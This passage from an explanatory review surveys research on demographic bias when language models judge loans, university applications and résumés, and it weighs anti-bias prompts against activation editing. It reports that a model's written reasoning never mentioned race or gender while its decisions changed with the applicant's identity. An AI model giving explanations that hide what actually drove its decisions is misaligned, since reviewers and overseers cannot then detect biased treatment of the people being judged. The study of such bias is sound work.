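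Real lenders' reasons also differ by race, but not in the same way. An analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that lenders gave "other" as a reason more often for applicants of colour than for comparable White applicants, and collateral less often. The models gave both reasons more often for minority tracts. The comparison is loose because the bank looked at the race of the applicants, not at their neighbourhoods.

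### Three anti-bias prompts

Agarwal and colleagues reran every application with each of three additions to the instructions. In the first, they told the model to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending, and not to discriminate. In the second, they told it to use only the financial facts and not to let the tract's characteristics influence the decision or the reasons. In the third, they gave the model the role of a fair-lending examiner and described any influence of neighbourhood demographics as illegal.

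The table gives the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points. The model denied the minority-tract version more often in every cell.

| Addition to the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Comply with the law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the tract | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

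No prompt reduced the gap in all four models. Telling the models to ignore the tract worked best. It cut Llama-3.1-8B's gap by more than half, but barely changed the finance model's gap and slightly widened Qwen's. The examiner role widened the gap in three of the four models, perhaps because it emphasised the neighbourhood without giving a clear rule for how to treat it.

The prompts also changed the reasons the models gave for denials. With nothing added to the prompt, the models cited "other" significantly more often for the minority-tract version in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group. That rose to 35 when the prompt mentioned the law and to 29 when it assigned the examiner role. Qwen changed the most. For Black tracts in Illinois, with the legal instruction, it gave fewer reasons on average for the minority-tract version than for the White-tract one (4.39 against 5.21),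 but cited "other" more often (in 68.1% of denials against 41.7%).

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that anti-bias prompts make "other" a bigger problem, but their detailed results show an exception. When the prompt told the models to ignore the tract, the number of combinations with this problem fell from 20 to 15. The same prompt also narrowed the difference in the number of reasons for most models. But it led Llama-3.1-8B to cite credit history more often for minority tracts in 10 of 15 combinations, where it had shown no gap before.

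These prompting results are less certain than the gaps measured without anti-bias text. The researchers sent all their requests in one chat format, which differed from the formats Llama, Mistral and Qwen had learned in training. The models still answered in the right form, but an unfamiliar format can change how much general instructions affect a model's answers, and those instructions contained the anti-bias text. In Chen and Xiao's résumé tests, format had a large effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

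All four models also had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a lender would more likely use a larger one. In Bowen and colleagues' study, a single sentence removed the approval gap. The difference between the results could come from the model, the format or the cue. The cue could matter because ignoring the word "Black" is easier than deciding which facts about a neighbourhood are legitimate.

### Turning a table into text

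Loan records usually come as tables, and software has to turn each row into text before a language model can read it. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) tested whether the format of that text affects the decision. They used public loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States, and wrote each record in several formats. One format listed items such as "age: 32, sex: female". Another was a full sentence about a 32-year-old woman applying for a 48-month loan. Others used HTML and LaTeX, two codes for laying out documents.

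Ten open models then predicted the outcome of each loan. The researchers compared them with logistic regression, a simple statistical method fitted to part of the same data. With the labelled list, no language model did better than logistic regression, and most did no better than a rule that gave every applicant the same answer. Other formats sometimes helped, but the best one varied with the model and the country. More natural sentences did not reliably improve the predictions.

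Showing the models a few solved cases beforehand raised their scores by 4.9% to 59.6%. The effect on fairness was much less consistent. With eight examples balanced between men and women, some formats produced gaps of more than 10 percentage points between creditworthy men and creditworthy women in the Ghanaian data.

The study's evidence on gender is weak, however. With the labelled list and no examples, Gemma-2-27B approved creditworthy men more often than creditworthy women by 17 points in the US data, but random guesses produced a gap of 35 points in the same data and 38 in the German data. The test sets appear too small to measure this kind of gap well. Several models had no gap, but the same is true of any model that approves everyone or denies everyone.

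A general-purpose model that wasn't trained on data about a lender's borrowers may predict repayment worse than a formula that costs almost nothing to run. Tripathy and Buckmann expect lenders to use a language model to extract facts from documents and a statistical model to estimate the risk. Bias in what the language model extracts could then affect the score, even if no one asked the language model for a decision.

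### Measuring bias when repayment is known

None of the paired tests above can show which of two conflicting decisions was right. If a model sets a 5% rate for one version of an applicant and 6% for the other, the test proves unequal treatment, but only repayment can show which rate matched the risk. A lender can check this using repayment records from loans it has already made.

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) followed 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019 at a large US fintech platform, a company that lends online through automated decisions. The platform's software was a statistical model, not a language model, and it did not use race or gender. The platform could not legally ask borrowers their race, so it had estimated race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names.

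Comparing approval rates would not have settled whether the platform discriminated, since groups can differ in creditworthiness. Comparing default rates can mislead too. Suppose a lender estimates everyone's risk of default perfectly and approves anyone whose risk is below 10%. If most approved borrowers in one group have a risk near 2% and most in another near 8%, the second group will default more often even though the lender applied the same rule to both.

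Coots and colleagues compared profits instead. A lender that prices risk correctly charges risky borrowers enough extra to cover their more frequent defaults, so loans to every group should earn about the same. If one group's loans earn more, the lender has charged that group too much for its risk. The researchers measured profit by the internal rate of return, which is the annual rate *r* that solves this equation:

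amount lent = sum over all months *t* of (repayment in month *t*) / (1 + *r*)^(*t*/12)

A lender that lends $1,000 and receives a payment of $1,080 a year later earns a return of 8%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, while those to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Black borrowers and men had therefore paid too little for their actual risk, and women too much.

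The researchers checked two other explanations for the gaps. A cautious lender may want a higher return on riskier loans, but the platform's profit targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, so caution would have produced the opposite pattern. Borrowers who shop around might accept only good offers, but the gaps remained when the researchers estimated returns as if everyone had taken the first loan offered.

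The likely cause was error in the risk estimates. The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute on the same information about borrowers. The substitute underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The platform's actual prices were consistent with these errors. Among borrowers who paid the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

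Adding race and gender to the substitute model corrected these errors, though its overall accuracy barely changed. Approvals would have fallen by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and risen by 1.5 points for women, and the average annual cost of a loan would have risen by 0.8 points for Black borrowers. But a lender that used race and gender this way would be committing disparate treatment. Leaving the errors in place could amount to disparate impact, at least under the credit rules in force before the 2026 changes.

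A paired test would have missed all of this because the platform's model never saw a name or a gender, so two applications that differed only in those details would always have received the same price. The profit test can also miss discrimination, because it covers only people who received loans. If a lender turned away Black applicants at random and priced the remaining loans fairly, the returns would look equal. The audit also covers a single lender, whose borrowers repaid their loans during the pandemic, when defaults may not have followed their usual pattern.

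Bowen and colleagues ran the closest comparable test of a language model. They matched 1,000 real mortgages from 2022 to records of the borrowers' true credit scores and any payments they later missed, then asked GPT-4 Turbo to set the interest rates. Borrowers it gave higher rates were more likely to fall behind. But once the researchers accounted for credit scores, the model's rates added almost nothing to the prediction of who would fall behind.

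When the prompt left out race, the model charged Black borrowers 30 basis points more than White borrowers on average. After adjustment for credit score and the two ratios, the gap was only about 5 basis points, which chance could explain. When the prompt stated each borrower's actual race, the adjusted gap was 43 basis points. Bowen and colleagues argue that the extra charge had no basis in risk, because Black and White borrowers fell behind about equally often. The estimate in their January 2026 slides is too imprecise to establish that the rates were similar. It is compatible with Black borrowers having a rate of missed payments anywhere from about 7 percentage points lower to 9 points higher than White borrowers, when the average for all borrowers was just under 10%.

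## What happens when a model reads university applications?

Universities have no test of their decisions as clear as the one lenders have, who eventually learn whether a borrower repays. Like employers, universities never see how rejected applicants would have done, and they usually want more than good grades. The EU AI Act lists education among its high-risk areas.

The evidence on admissions is much thinner than that on hiring. It consists mainly of one large experiment with invented applicants and small models, one trial that did not measure agreement with human reviewers, and one study of real applications in which the researchers added the bias themselves. Vohra and Ravikiran's audit did not cover admissions.

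### Which universities use AI, and for what

Virginia Tech has published unusually specific rules for using a model to score application essays. Two people used to score each of an applicant's four short essays on a 12-point scale. For the 2025–26 admissions cycle, the university replaced one of the two readers with a large language model (Virginia Tech, 2025). If the two scores differ by more than two points, a second person reads the essay. The threshold was four points when both readers were people. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), the model only confirms the human reader's score, and admissions staff make every final decision.

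The university had received a record 57,622 applications the year before. Its head of enrolment told the Associated Press that the tool can scan about 250,000 essays in under an hour, while a person takes about two minutes per essay (Gecker, 2025, *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*). He expected it to save at least 8,000 hours of reading.

The two-point rule catches large errors but can miss small systematic ones. If the model scored one group's essays two points too low, many of its scores would still be close enough to the human reader's that nobody would check them. Virginia Tech says its researchers tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but in its announcement it doesn't give the results or explain how it combines the two scores.

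The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) has used an older kind of software, Project Essay Grade, since 2019, according to The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025). The program compares an essay's features with those of essays people have already graded, and predicts a score from 1 to 4. UNC chose it to assess grammar, complexity and mechanics, not content. Readers can override the score, and UNC does not use it to eliminate applicants in a first round. UNC also says a person reads every essay, according to The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC confirms admissions essays are reviewed by Durham-based company's technology* (2025). A language model can respond to content as well, such as what an applicant writes about family or illness, so the applicant's background has more ways to affect the score.

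Gecker describes three other universities' plans and tools from autumn 2025. At Caltech, a chatbot interviews applicants on video about research projects they have submitted, and faculty review the interviews. Georgia Tech uses AI to read transfer students' transcripts, so staff no longer have to type in each course. Stony Brook also uses AI on transcripts and was testing summaries of essays and recommendation letters that point out circumstances such as a parent's death. These summaries affect what an admissions officer notices, though they don't decide anything. An officer who read only the summary would not know if it had left out a bereavement.

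Nobody has a reliable count of how many universities use language models to read applications. In September 2026, the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, how widely colleges use AI in admissions and how they check that it is accurate and impartial. The committee's letter mentions reports that some colleges use AI for final decisions or are considering it, but doesn't name the colleges.

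### What a model learns from past scores

Virginia Tech trained its model on past applicants' essays and its scoring rubric, and UNC's software learned from scores given by the university's strongest readers. If past readers favoured one group, software trained on their scores could favour that group too.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured how much gender bias in admissions scores a model would pick up. They used 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They turned the résumés, transcripts, letters and essays into embeddings and trained a statistical model to predict the scores from those embeddings. Then they added an average of *b* points to the men's scores, subtracted the same from the women's, and trained the model again.

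To measure the resulting bias, they made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and other gendered words. Their estimates imply:

male version's score − female version's score = 2*b* × 0.91 − 0.64

The researchers' added bias gave men an advantage of 2*b* points, and the model passed on 91% of it. Before they added any bias, the model favoured women by about 0.64 points, although that estimate is imprecise. With *b* equal to 1, the male version of an application would therefore score about 1.2 points higher than the female version. The researchers had left out the field that recorded gender, but the embeddings still revealed it almost perfectly.

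The initial advantage for women nearly disappeared when the researchers gave the model more information about the applicants. The model had probably been using gender as a proxy for something the embeddings did not capture, so the advantage does not show that the admissions officers favoured women. A university that found such a gap could easily blame its admissions officers for a fault in its software.

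Isley and colleagues then had language models score each application on hundreds of specific items, such as past coursework and work experience, and used these scores instead of the embeddings. Statistical models trained on these scores produced smaller disparities between groups and selected stronger cohorts. This suggests that language models may be safer for extracting defined facts than for giving a general impression of an applicant, though the bias in this test was artificial and the applications came from a single programme.

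### A trial at Purdue

*Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes how Purdue University screened applications to its 2026 summer research programme for undergraduates. The programme received about 3,000 applications. Fixed rules, such as a minimum grade average of 3.2, reduced these to about 1,200, and GPT-5.2 then used a rubric to score each remaining applicant's statement of purpose.

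The rubric had six parts worth up to three points each, covering motivation, initiative, understanding of the programme, career plans, learning from experience and problem solving. For every score, the model had to give a strength and a weakness and quote the statement as evidence. The researchers also gave it about nine statements that the programme coordinator had already scored. They found that the model did better when the rubric described observable behaviour, such as applying for competitive opportunities, instead of qualities like "contagious enthusiasm".

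The scoring took 4.6 hours and cost $25. The coordinator then went through the applicants in order of total score and chose the shortlist in about four hours. In earlier years, recruiting and coordinating a team of graders had taken weeks.

It is unknown how well the model agreed with human reviewers. Aggarwal and colleagues adjusted the prompt until the model's scores matched the coordinator's on the example statements, so those scores can't be used to test agreement. They compared other scores only informally. They did not calculate quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) describes it as the usual measure in this field.

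They did compare three OpenAI models. The gap between the highest and lowest of the three scores averaged no more than about two points for statements that GPT-5.2 scored at 13 or more out of 18, and at least four points for those it scored below 10. The scores were therefore least dependable for the applicants at the bottom of the list, whom the coordinator reached last.

The main safeguard was the coordinator, who had the statements as well as the scores. But if the coordinator covered all 1,200 applicants in four hours, each got about 12 seconds, enough to check a quotation but not to find a strength the model overlooked in a statement of 500 to 2,000 words. The researchers also recommend removing names where possible and using a paid service that does not train on applicants' text. They have not yet compared scores across groups of applicants. Applicants received credit under the rubric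 for mentioning particular Purdue departments or faculty, which may favour students who have good advisers or use a chatbot that can look up the names.

### When background may count

Many selective US universities practise *holistic review*, which means they judge an applicant's grades, activities and personal qualities together and in light of the applicant's circumstances. A dip in grades may count for less if the student was ill that year, and a modest list of activities may be impressive for someone who looked after siblings every afternoon.

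Paired tests are harder to interpret in admissions than in hiring. An employer can hardly defend a model that changes its answer because of a name. But a university may want its model's answer to change when an applicant's parents never went to college, in which case giving the same answer both times might be the mistake. The test still measures how much a detail affects the answer, but someone has to decide how much it should. Race is a separate issue, because US universities are no longer allowed to give weight to race itself.

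Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, ran the largest experiment on this question. They generated 30,000 applicant profiles in which grades, test scores and activities were related to family income roughly as they are among real applicants. The profiles also gave the applicant's ZIP code, type of high school, eligibility for a low-income fee waiver, and whether they were a *first-generation* student (the first in their family to attend college). The profiles contained no names, essays or letters.

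Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters acted as admissions committee members at 60 real US colleges and answered "admit" or "reject". These decisions made up 4.8 million of the study's roughly 5 million prompts. The researchers compared different applicants statistically, adjusting for academic performance and the selectivity of the college, rather than using matched pairs.

Moving up one fifth of the academic performance ranking multiplied the odds of admission (the chance of admission divided by the chance of rejection) by 2.45 to 3.83. Qualifying for a fee waiver multiplied the odds by 1.86 to 5.87, and first-generation status also raised them considerably.

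The size of this preference depended on the model and the prompt. When the prompt stated the college's exact acceptance rate, a fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by 4.15 for Gemma, 2.42 for Mistral and 1.59 for Qwen. If an applicant without a waiver had a 20% chance of admission, an otherwise similar applicant with one would have a 51% chance with Gemma, 38% with Mistral and 28% with Qwen. Among the academically strongest applicants to the most selective colleges, Gemma admitted 27% of those from the poorest fifth, more than four times its rate for the richest fifth.

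ZIP codes had a much weaker effect, and in the opposite direction. An area one fifth higher in the income ranking raised the odds by 3% to 8%. Neighbourhood had a large effect in Agarwal and colleagues' lending experiment, but the prompt in that experiment stated the area's income level and minority share, so a model may infer little from a ZIP code alone.

The models also differed in how many applicants they admitted. Mistral accepted at least 40% even at colleges that accept fewer than 15%, while Llama rejected almost everyone. At moderately selective colleges, Gemma admitted 74% when the prompt gave only the range of the colleges' acceptance rates, and 33% when it gave the exact figure. A university that used one of these models without setting a limit on places could change an applicant's chances more by rewording the prompt than by changing its policy on disadvantage.

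### Asking for reasons

In about 240,000 further prompts, the models also had to justify their decisions in up to five sentences. The results don't settle whether this strengthened the preference for poorer applicants, though Nghiem and colleagues conclude that it did. Models overturned rejections more often for poorer applicants than for richer ones, but the effects of fee waivers and first-generation status on the odds of admission generally shrank. The two measures can diverge because asking for reasons also changed how many applicants each model admitted. Llama, for example, went from rejecting nearly everyone to admitting a plausible number.

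The models' written explanations show where they departed from holistic review. In a sample of 60,000 explanations, 66.8% mentioned first-generation status and 43.9% mentioned fee waivers. The models often treated these as items on a checklist, crediting applicants who had them and marking down those who did not. Holistic review allows a university to credit applicants for overcoming hardship without treating a comfortable childhood as a weakness. The explanations may not reflect the real reasons for the decisions, and larger models that also read an essay might weigh circumstances more sensibly.

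### Choosing between applicants from different countries

*Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) suggests that larger models may also favour apparent need, though it tested academic requests, not admissions. Five models played a professor who could share a paper, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people of the same academic rank. One came from the Global North and the other from the Global South, a loose grouping of mostly poorer countries that also includes rich ones such as Qatar. The researchers tested every pair of countries in both orders.

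Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the person from the Global South 87% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 80% and GPT-4o 75%. The small models usually chose the other person. Llama 3.1 8B chose the person from the Global South 30% of the time and Gemma 3n 15%. National income explained most of the larger models' preference. They nearly always chose people from very poor countries such as Rwanda, but showed little or no preference for the Global South when the two countries were equally rich.

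Academic rank also affected the models' choices. Given four people of different ranks from the same country, GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate in 1,567 of 1,568 decisions, while Claude favoured tenured professors when the request was for a CV.

In a pilot, when the models received one request at a time, they approved every one regardless of country. The preferences appeared only when the models had to choose, as a university must when it has more good applicants than places. But the professor had almost no information except country and rank, whereas an application contains years of achievement. Preferences may also differ between tasks. Llama 3.1 favoured people from the Global North here, whatever their country's income, but in Nghiem and colleagues' experiment it often cited hardship as a reason to admit weaker students.

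## Does telling a model to be fair work, and does editing it work better?

The simplest remedy for a biased model is a prompt telling it to avoid bias. In the mortgage tests, one such prompt removed GPT-4 Turbo's racial gap in approvals, but others widened the gaps in some small models. Anyone can write such a prompt, even for a model on another company's servers. A more technical remedy is to change the numbers a model computes while it reads an application, so that race or gender has less influence on the answer.

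### Early success with Claude 2.0

Much of the early optimism about anti-bias prompts comes from *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023). To test many kinds of decision, the researchers, all at the AI company Anthropic, had a language model write questions such as whether to approve a loan, make a job offer or grant parole, and kept 70 of the 96 it produced. "Yes" was always the good outcome for the person concerned. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 9,450 versions, and recorded the probability that Claude 2.0 would answer "yes". A second set used names to signal race and gender instead of stating them.

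A difference in probabilities can hide bias. If a model says yes to 95% of one group, no other group can be far ahead of it. Tamkin and colleagues therefore converted each probability *p* into log odds, which have no upper or lower limit:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

discrimination score = average logit for a group − average logit for 60-year-old White men

A score of zero means equal treatment, and a positive score means the model favours the group. If White men had a 50% chance of a "yes", a group with a score of 1 would have a 73% chance.

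Without an anti-bias prompt, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-White group, and was less favourable to people over 60. The racial effects were much smaller when only a name signalled race, and the difference for Black names could be due to chance.

The researchers then added sentences to the end of the questions. One of the most effective additions told the model that discrimination was illegal. Another said that the person's details appeared only because of a technical quirk and asked the model to decide as if those details were missing. Each lowered the average score to about 0.15. The new decisions still had a correlation of about 0.92 with the old ones, so Claude 2.0 had not given everyone the same answer. The correlation does not show that the decisions were good, since the questions had no right answers.

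A score of 0.15 is low but could still matter in close decisions. It would raise a 50% chance to about 54%, but a 90% chance only to 91%. The test described each person in a single paragraph, while a real application may run to several pages. Tamkin and colleagues warn that good results on their test do not justify using a model for such decisions.

### What realistic prompts changed

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether anti-bias prompts still work when the instructions look more like an employer's. They used up to 120 real résumés from IT workers and gave each one names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman. They asked the model whether to interview each applicant.

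Every request included one of four anti-bias prompts:

- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal;
- a strong warning adapted from Tamkin and colleagues;
- an instruction to look for hidden assumptions;
- a long statement about judging everyone on skills and experience.

In the simple version of the test, racial gaps were small. The researchers then added Meta's name, three office locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table gives the racial gap in interview recommendations, in percentage points, averaged over the four prompts. Black applicants were recommended more often except where marked.

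| Model | Simple test | With Meta's details |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.7, White applicants ahead | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Women were also ahead of men in all seven models once the prompt included Meta's details, by 0.3 to 6.8 points. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused this, so they deleted it and retested the three commercial models, but the gaps stayed about the same size. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in favour of Black and female applicants.

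None of the four anti-bias prompts was reliably the best. The strong warning forbade favouring historically disadvantaged groups, but Black applicants were still ahead in all seven models, by 1.8 to 10.8 points. That warning produced Mistral's smallest gap, 4.1 points, but one of Gemini's largest, 10.8.

Part of the increase occurred because the simple test was too easy to pass. Gemma-2 27B recommended about 95% of applicants in the simple test and 80% with Meta's details. Its racial gap quadrupled in percentage points but grew only from about 0.10 to 0.13 in log odds, so the preference mostly existed already and was hard to see when nearly everyone was recommended. Mistral's gap grew from 0.17 to 0.49 in log odds, so its treatment of the two groups did change.

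All the study's published results come from requests that included an anti-bias prompt, so they show how much bias remained but not whether the prompts reduced it, increased it or had no effect. The requests also lacked a detailed job description, which a real employer would normally supply.

### Reasons that never mention race

Asking the models for one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer seemed to help. With Meta's details in the prompt, Gemini's racial gap fell from 8.4 points to almost zero. Karvonen and Marks say reasoning eliminated the bias, but their detailed results show that GPT-4o still favoured Black applicants under all four anti-bias prompts, by just under 4 points on average.

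The researchers then told the models to accept only applicants in roughly the top 10%. Gemini's gap returned to 7.4 points, and GPT-4o's rose slightly to 4.6. The gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they used here because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone, rose from 2.4 to 7.8.

When given the strict rule and told to look for hidden assumptions, GPT-4o recommended 12.6% of Black applicants and 6.3% of White applicants. The impact ratio was 0.5, below the usual warning level of 0.8.

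Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They then tested Claude Sonnet 4 in its longer reasoning mode, with a slightly looser rule, and it favoured Black and female applicants by 10 to 11 points. Its decision on 63 résumés changed when the applicant's identity changed. Neither race nor gender appeared in its reasoning for any of those decisions.

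In one example, the résumé showed about 20 years of IT experience, mostly in the military. When the applicant was named Tamika Williams, the model recommended an interview on the grounds that her skills would transfer to a private company. It rejected the applicant when the name was Todd Baker, citing his military background and lack of experience at a modern technology company. Either explanation would look sensible to someone who saw only one of the files. Chance could explain the difference in a single pair, but probably not a gap of 10 points across the whole set.

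Bias also appeared when the models had to infer race from an applicant's college. The researchers removed the names and added one line about membership of an alumni technology network at either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. With Meta's details in the prompt, four open models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges by 2.3 to 7.6 points. The colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, so race may not explain the whole gap.

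### Other instructions

An employer might instead ask the model for reasons or appeal to the company's values. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested both approaches on seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They used 120 résumés with men's and women's names, or with neutral names followed by pronouns. The models rated each applicant's qualifications, decided whether to hire and proposed a salary.

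With ordinary instructions, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, but most of them offered women less pay. Neither remedy consistently reduced these differences, and some of the largest appeared with a remedy in place. One Llama 2 model became up to three times as likely to hire women as men. With a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion, Mistral offered women in consulting 89 cents for every dollar it offered men.

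The models also hired 15% to 26% fewer applicants when asked to give reasons, and 34% to 40% fewer when the prompt included the diversity statement as well. An employer that asked for reasons as a safeguard could unintentionally reject many more people.

The comparison between remedies is less reliable than these figures. Gerszberg and colleagues measured bias with p-values, which indicate how easily chance could produce a difference but not how large the difference is. A small gap in a large sample can therefore count as more bias than a large gap in a small one. The work began as a 2024 master's thesis, so the models it tested are old.

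*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format. On average, the models scored women 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale. The researchers then told the models, in Japanese, to ignore the name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. Women still scored 0.14 points higher, and chance could explain the small reduction. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the difference in the models they could test. The researchers tried only one wording of the instruction, so another might work better.

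Two other studies tested ways of making a model judge more carefully. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a test of 18 models on résumés from Singapore, found that asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias and may have increased it in some models. In the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, assigning models the role of a senior HR expert with fairness training widened the salary gap between men and women in some models and narrowed it in others. The role also included more experience and a structured way of setting pay, so the result does not isolate the effect of the training.

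### Separating the scores

A scoring procedure may work better than a general instruction to be neutral. In theory, an irrelevant detail can influence an overall verdict more easily than several separate scores that each need their own evidence. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, tested this on a different bias, a preference for applicants who speak well of AI.

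Researchers rewrote the introductions of 566 résumés to present the applicant as trusting AI, being sceptical of it, using it as a practical tool or not mentioning it. GPT-4o then compared two versions of the same résumé. In one condition, the prompt told it to ignore attitudes to AI unless they showed relevant skills. In another, it scored skills, impact and professionalism separately, and the final score was the average of the three. It recorded the applicant's attitude to AI in a separate field that did not affect the score.

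The table shows how often the model chose the first version minus how often it chose the second, as a percentage of all comparisons. Zero means no preference, and a negative number means the model preferred the second version.

| Comparison | Ordinary prompt | Told to ignore attitudes | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts AI / practical user | 37 | −42 | −11 |
| Trusts AI / no mention | 81 | 4 | 14 |
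| Practical user / no mention | 81 | 74 | 50 |
| Trusts AI / sceptical | 81 | 59 | 54 |
| Practical user / sceptical | 79 | 92 | 78 |
| No mention / sceptical | 13 | 82 | 63 |

The average preference across the six comparisons, ignoring direction, fell from 62 to 59 with the plain instruction and to 45 with separate scores. Both methods made GPT-4o much harder on sceptics when the other applicant did not mention AI. The plain instruction also made GPT-4o favour practical users over people who trusted AI, reversing its earlier preference.

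Separate scores could plausibly help with race and gender too, but Mao and colleagues did not test this. A model can record an opinion about AI in a separate field, but a name may affect how it reads the rest of the résumé.

### Moving activations to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the influence of race and gender inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every word or part of a word as a list of numbers, called *activations*. If these numbers differ consistently between texts about Black people and texts about White people, later layers can use the difference in a decision.

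To find the difference, the researchers used scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues instead of résumés. They carried out these steps at each layer, separately for race and gender:

1. They averaged the activations for texts about one group, which gave a list *r*₁, and for texts about the other group, which gave *r*₂.

2. They subtracted one average from the other to find the direction in which the groups differed. They divided each number by its usual variation, σ, so that numbers which always vary widely did not dominate, and then scaled the result to a length of 1:

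   *d* = (*r*₁ − *r*₂) / (σ + 0.0001)

   *u* = *d* / ‖*d*‖

3. They found the midpoint between the two groups along this direction:

   *b* = ½ (*r*₁·*u* + *r*₂·*u*)

   The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results.

4. While the model read an application, they moved every activation *v* to that midpoint:

   *v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*) *u*

The term *v*·*u*, called the projection, is the activation's position along the direction *u*. The last formula replaces that position with *b* and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. To edit race and gender together, the researchers subtracted a correction for each.

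In the simplest case, an activation has only one number. Suppose it averages 8 for texts about White people and 4 for texts about Black people. The direction *u* is 1, and the midpoint *b* is 6. An applicant with a value of 9 moves to 9 − (9 − 6) = 6. An applicant with a value of 3 moves to 3 − (3 − 6), which is also 6. This number therefore no longer distinguishes the two applicants in later layers.

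Real activations contain thousands of numbers, so an edit that targets race can leave other information intact. For example, if a second number had nothing to do with race, the edit would change an activation of (9, 2) to (6, 2).

Setting the first number to zero would also make the two applicants equal. But zero is far from both 8 and 4, and later layers may not work properly with a value they rarely receive. When Karvonen and Marks tried zero, the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers.

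### Results and costs of editing

The researchers edited four open models and repeated the test with Meta's details. The table gives the share of applicants each model recommended for interview, averaged over the four anti-bias prompts. The last column gives the change in the model's score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

| Model | White applicants, before and after | Black applicants, before and after | Change in MMLU, in points |
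|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 34%, 33% | 46%, 33% | −0.10 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48%, 67% | 59%, 67% | −3.71 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81%, 86% | 85%, 87% | −1.11 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79%, 80% | 81%, 79% | −0.48 |

Editing reduced the average racial gap to 0.6 points or less in every model. It also worked on the test with colleges, where the largest remaining gap was 2.1 points, now in favour of Georgetown and Emory. Karvonen and Marks had found the racial direction in texts unrelated to these colleges, so the success of editing on this test suggests that the models had inferred race from the college.

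An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, cited by Karvonen and Marks, removed only about half of the racial bias in two smaller models and worked poorly when the prompt changed. The newer method carried over from short scenarios to full résumés and from one company to another.

The remaining bias was sometimes larger than the average gaps suggest. Karvonen and Marks report that it was always below 2.5 points, but this holds only for averages over the four prompts, where gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. When instructed to look for hidden assumptions, the edited Gemma-3 12B still recommended women 5.4 points more often than men. Each single-prompt figure comes from about 220 pairs, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

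Editing also changed who got an interview in ways that the gap does not show. Mistral became fairer by recommending fewer Black applicants, while its rate for White applicants barely changed. Gemma-3 12B recommended both groups more often than it had recommended either one before. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but that would not explain why Gemma-3 12B became more lenient towards everyone. An employer that edited a model would need to set a new cutoff and check that the model still picked the better applicants, which MMLU can't show because it tests general knowledge.

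The method also needs access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can download these for an open model such as Gemma. An employer that uses Claude, GPT or Gemini through the developer's servers cannot edit the activations, so the developer would have to do it. The researchers tested editing only on open models, and only for differences between Black and White people and between men and women. Age, disability and other racial groups would need their own directions, and the study doesn't show how many edits would start to harm a model's other abilities.

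### Race information behind equal decisions

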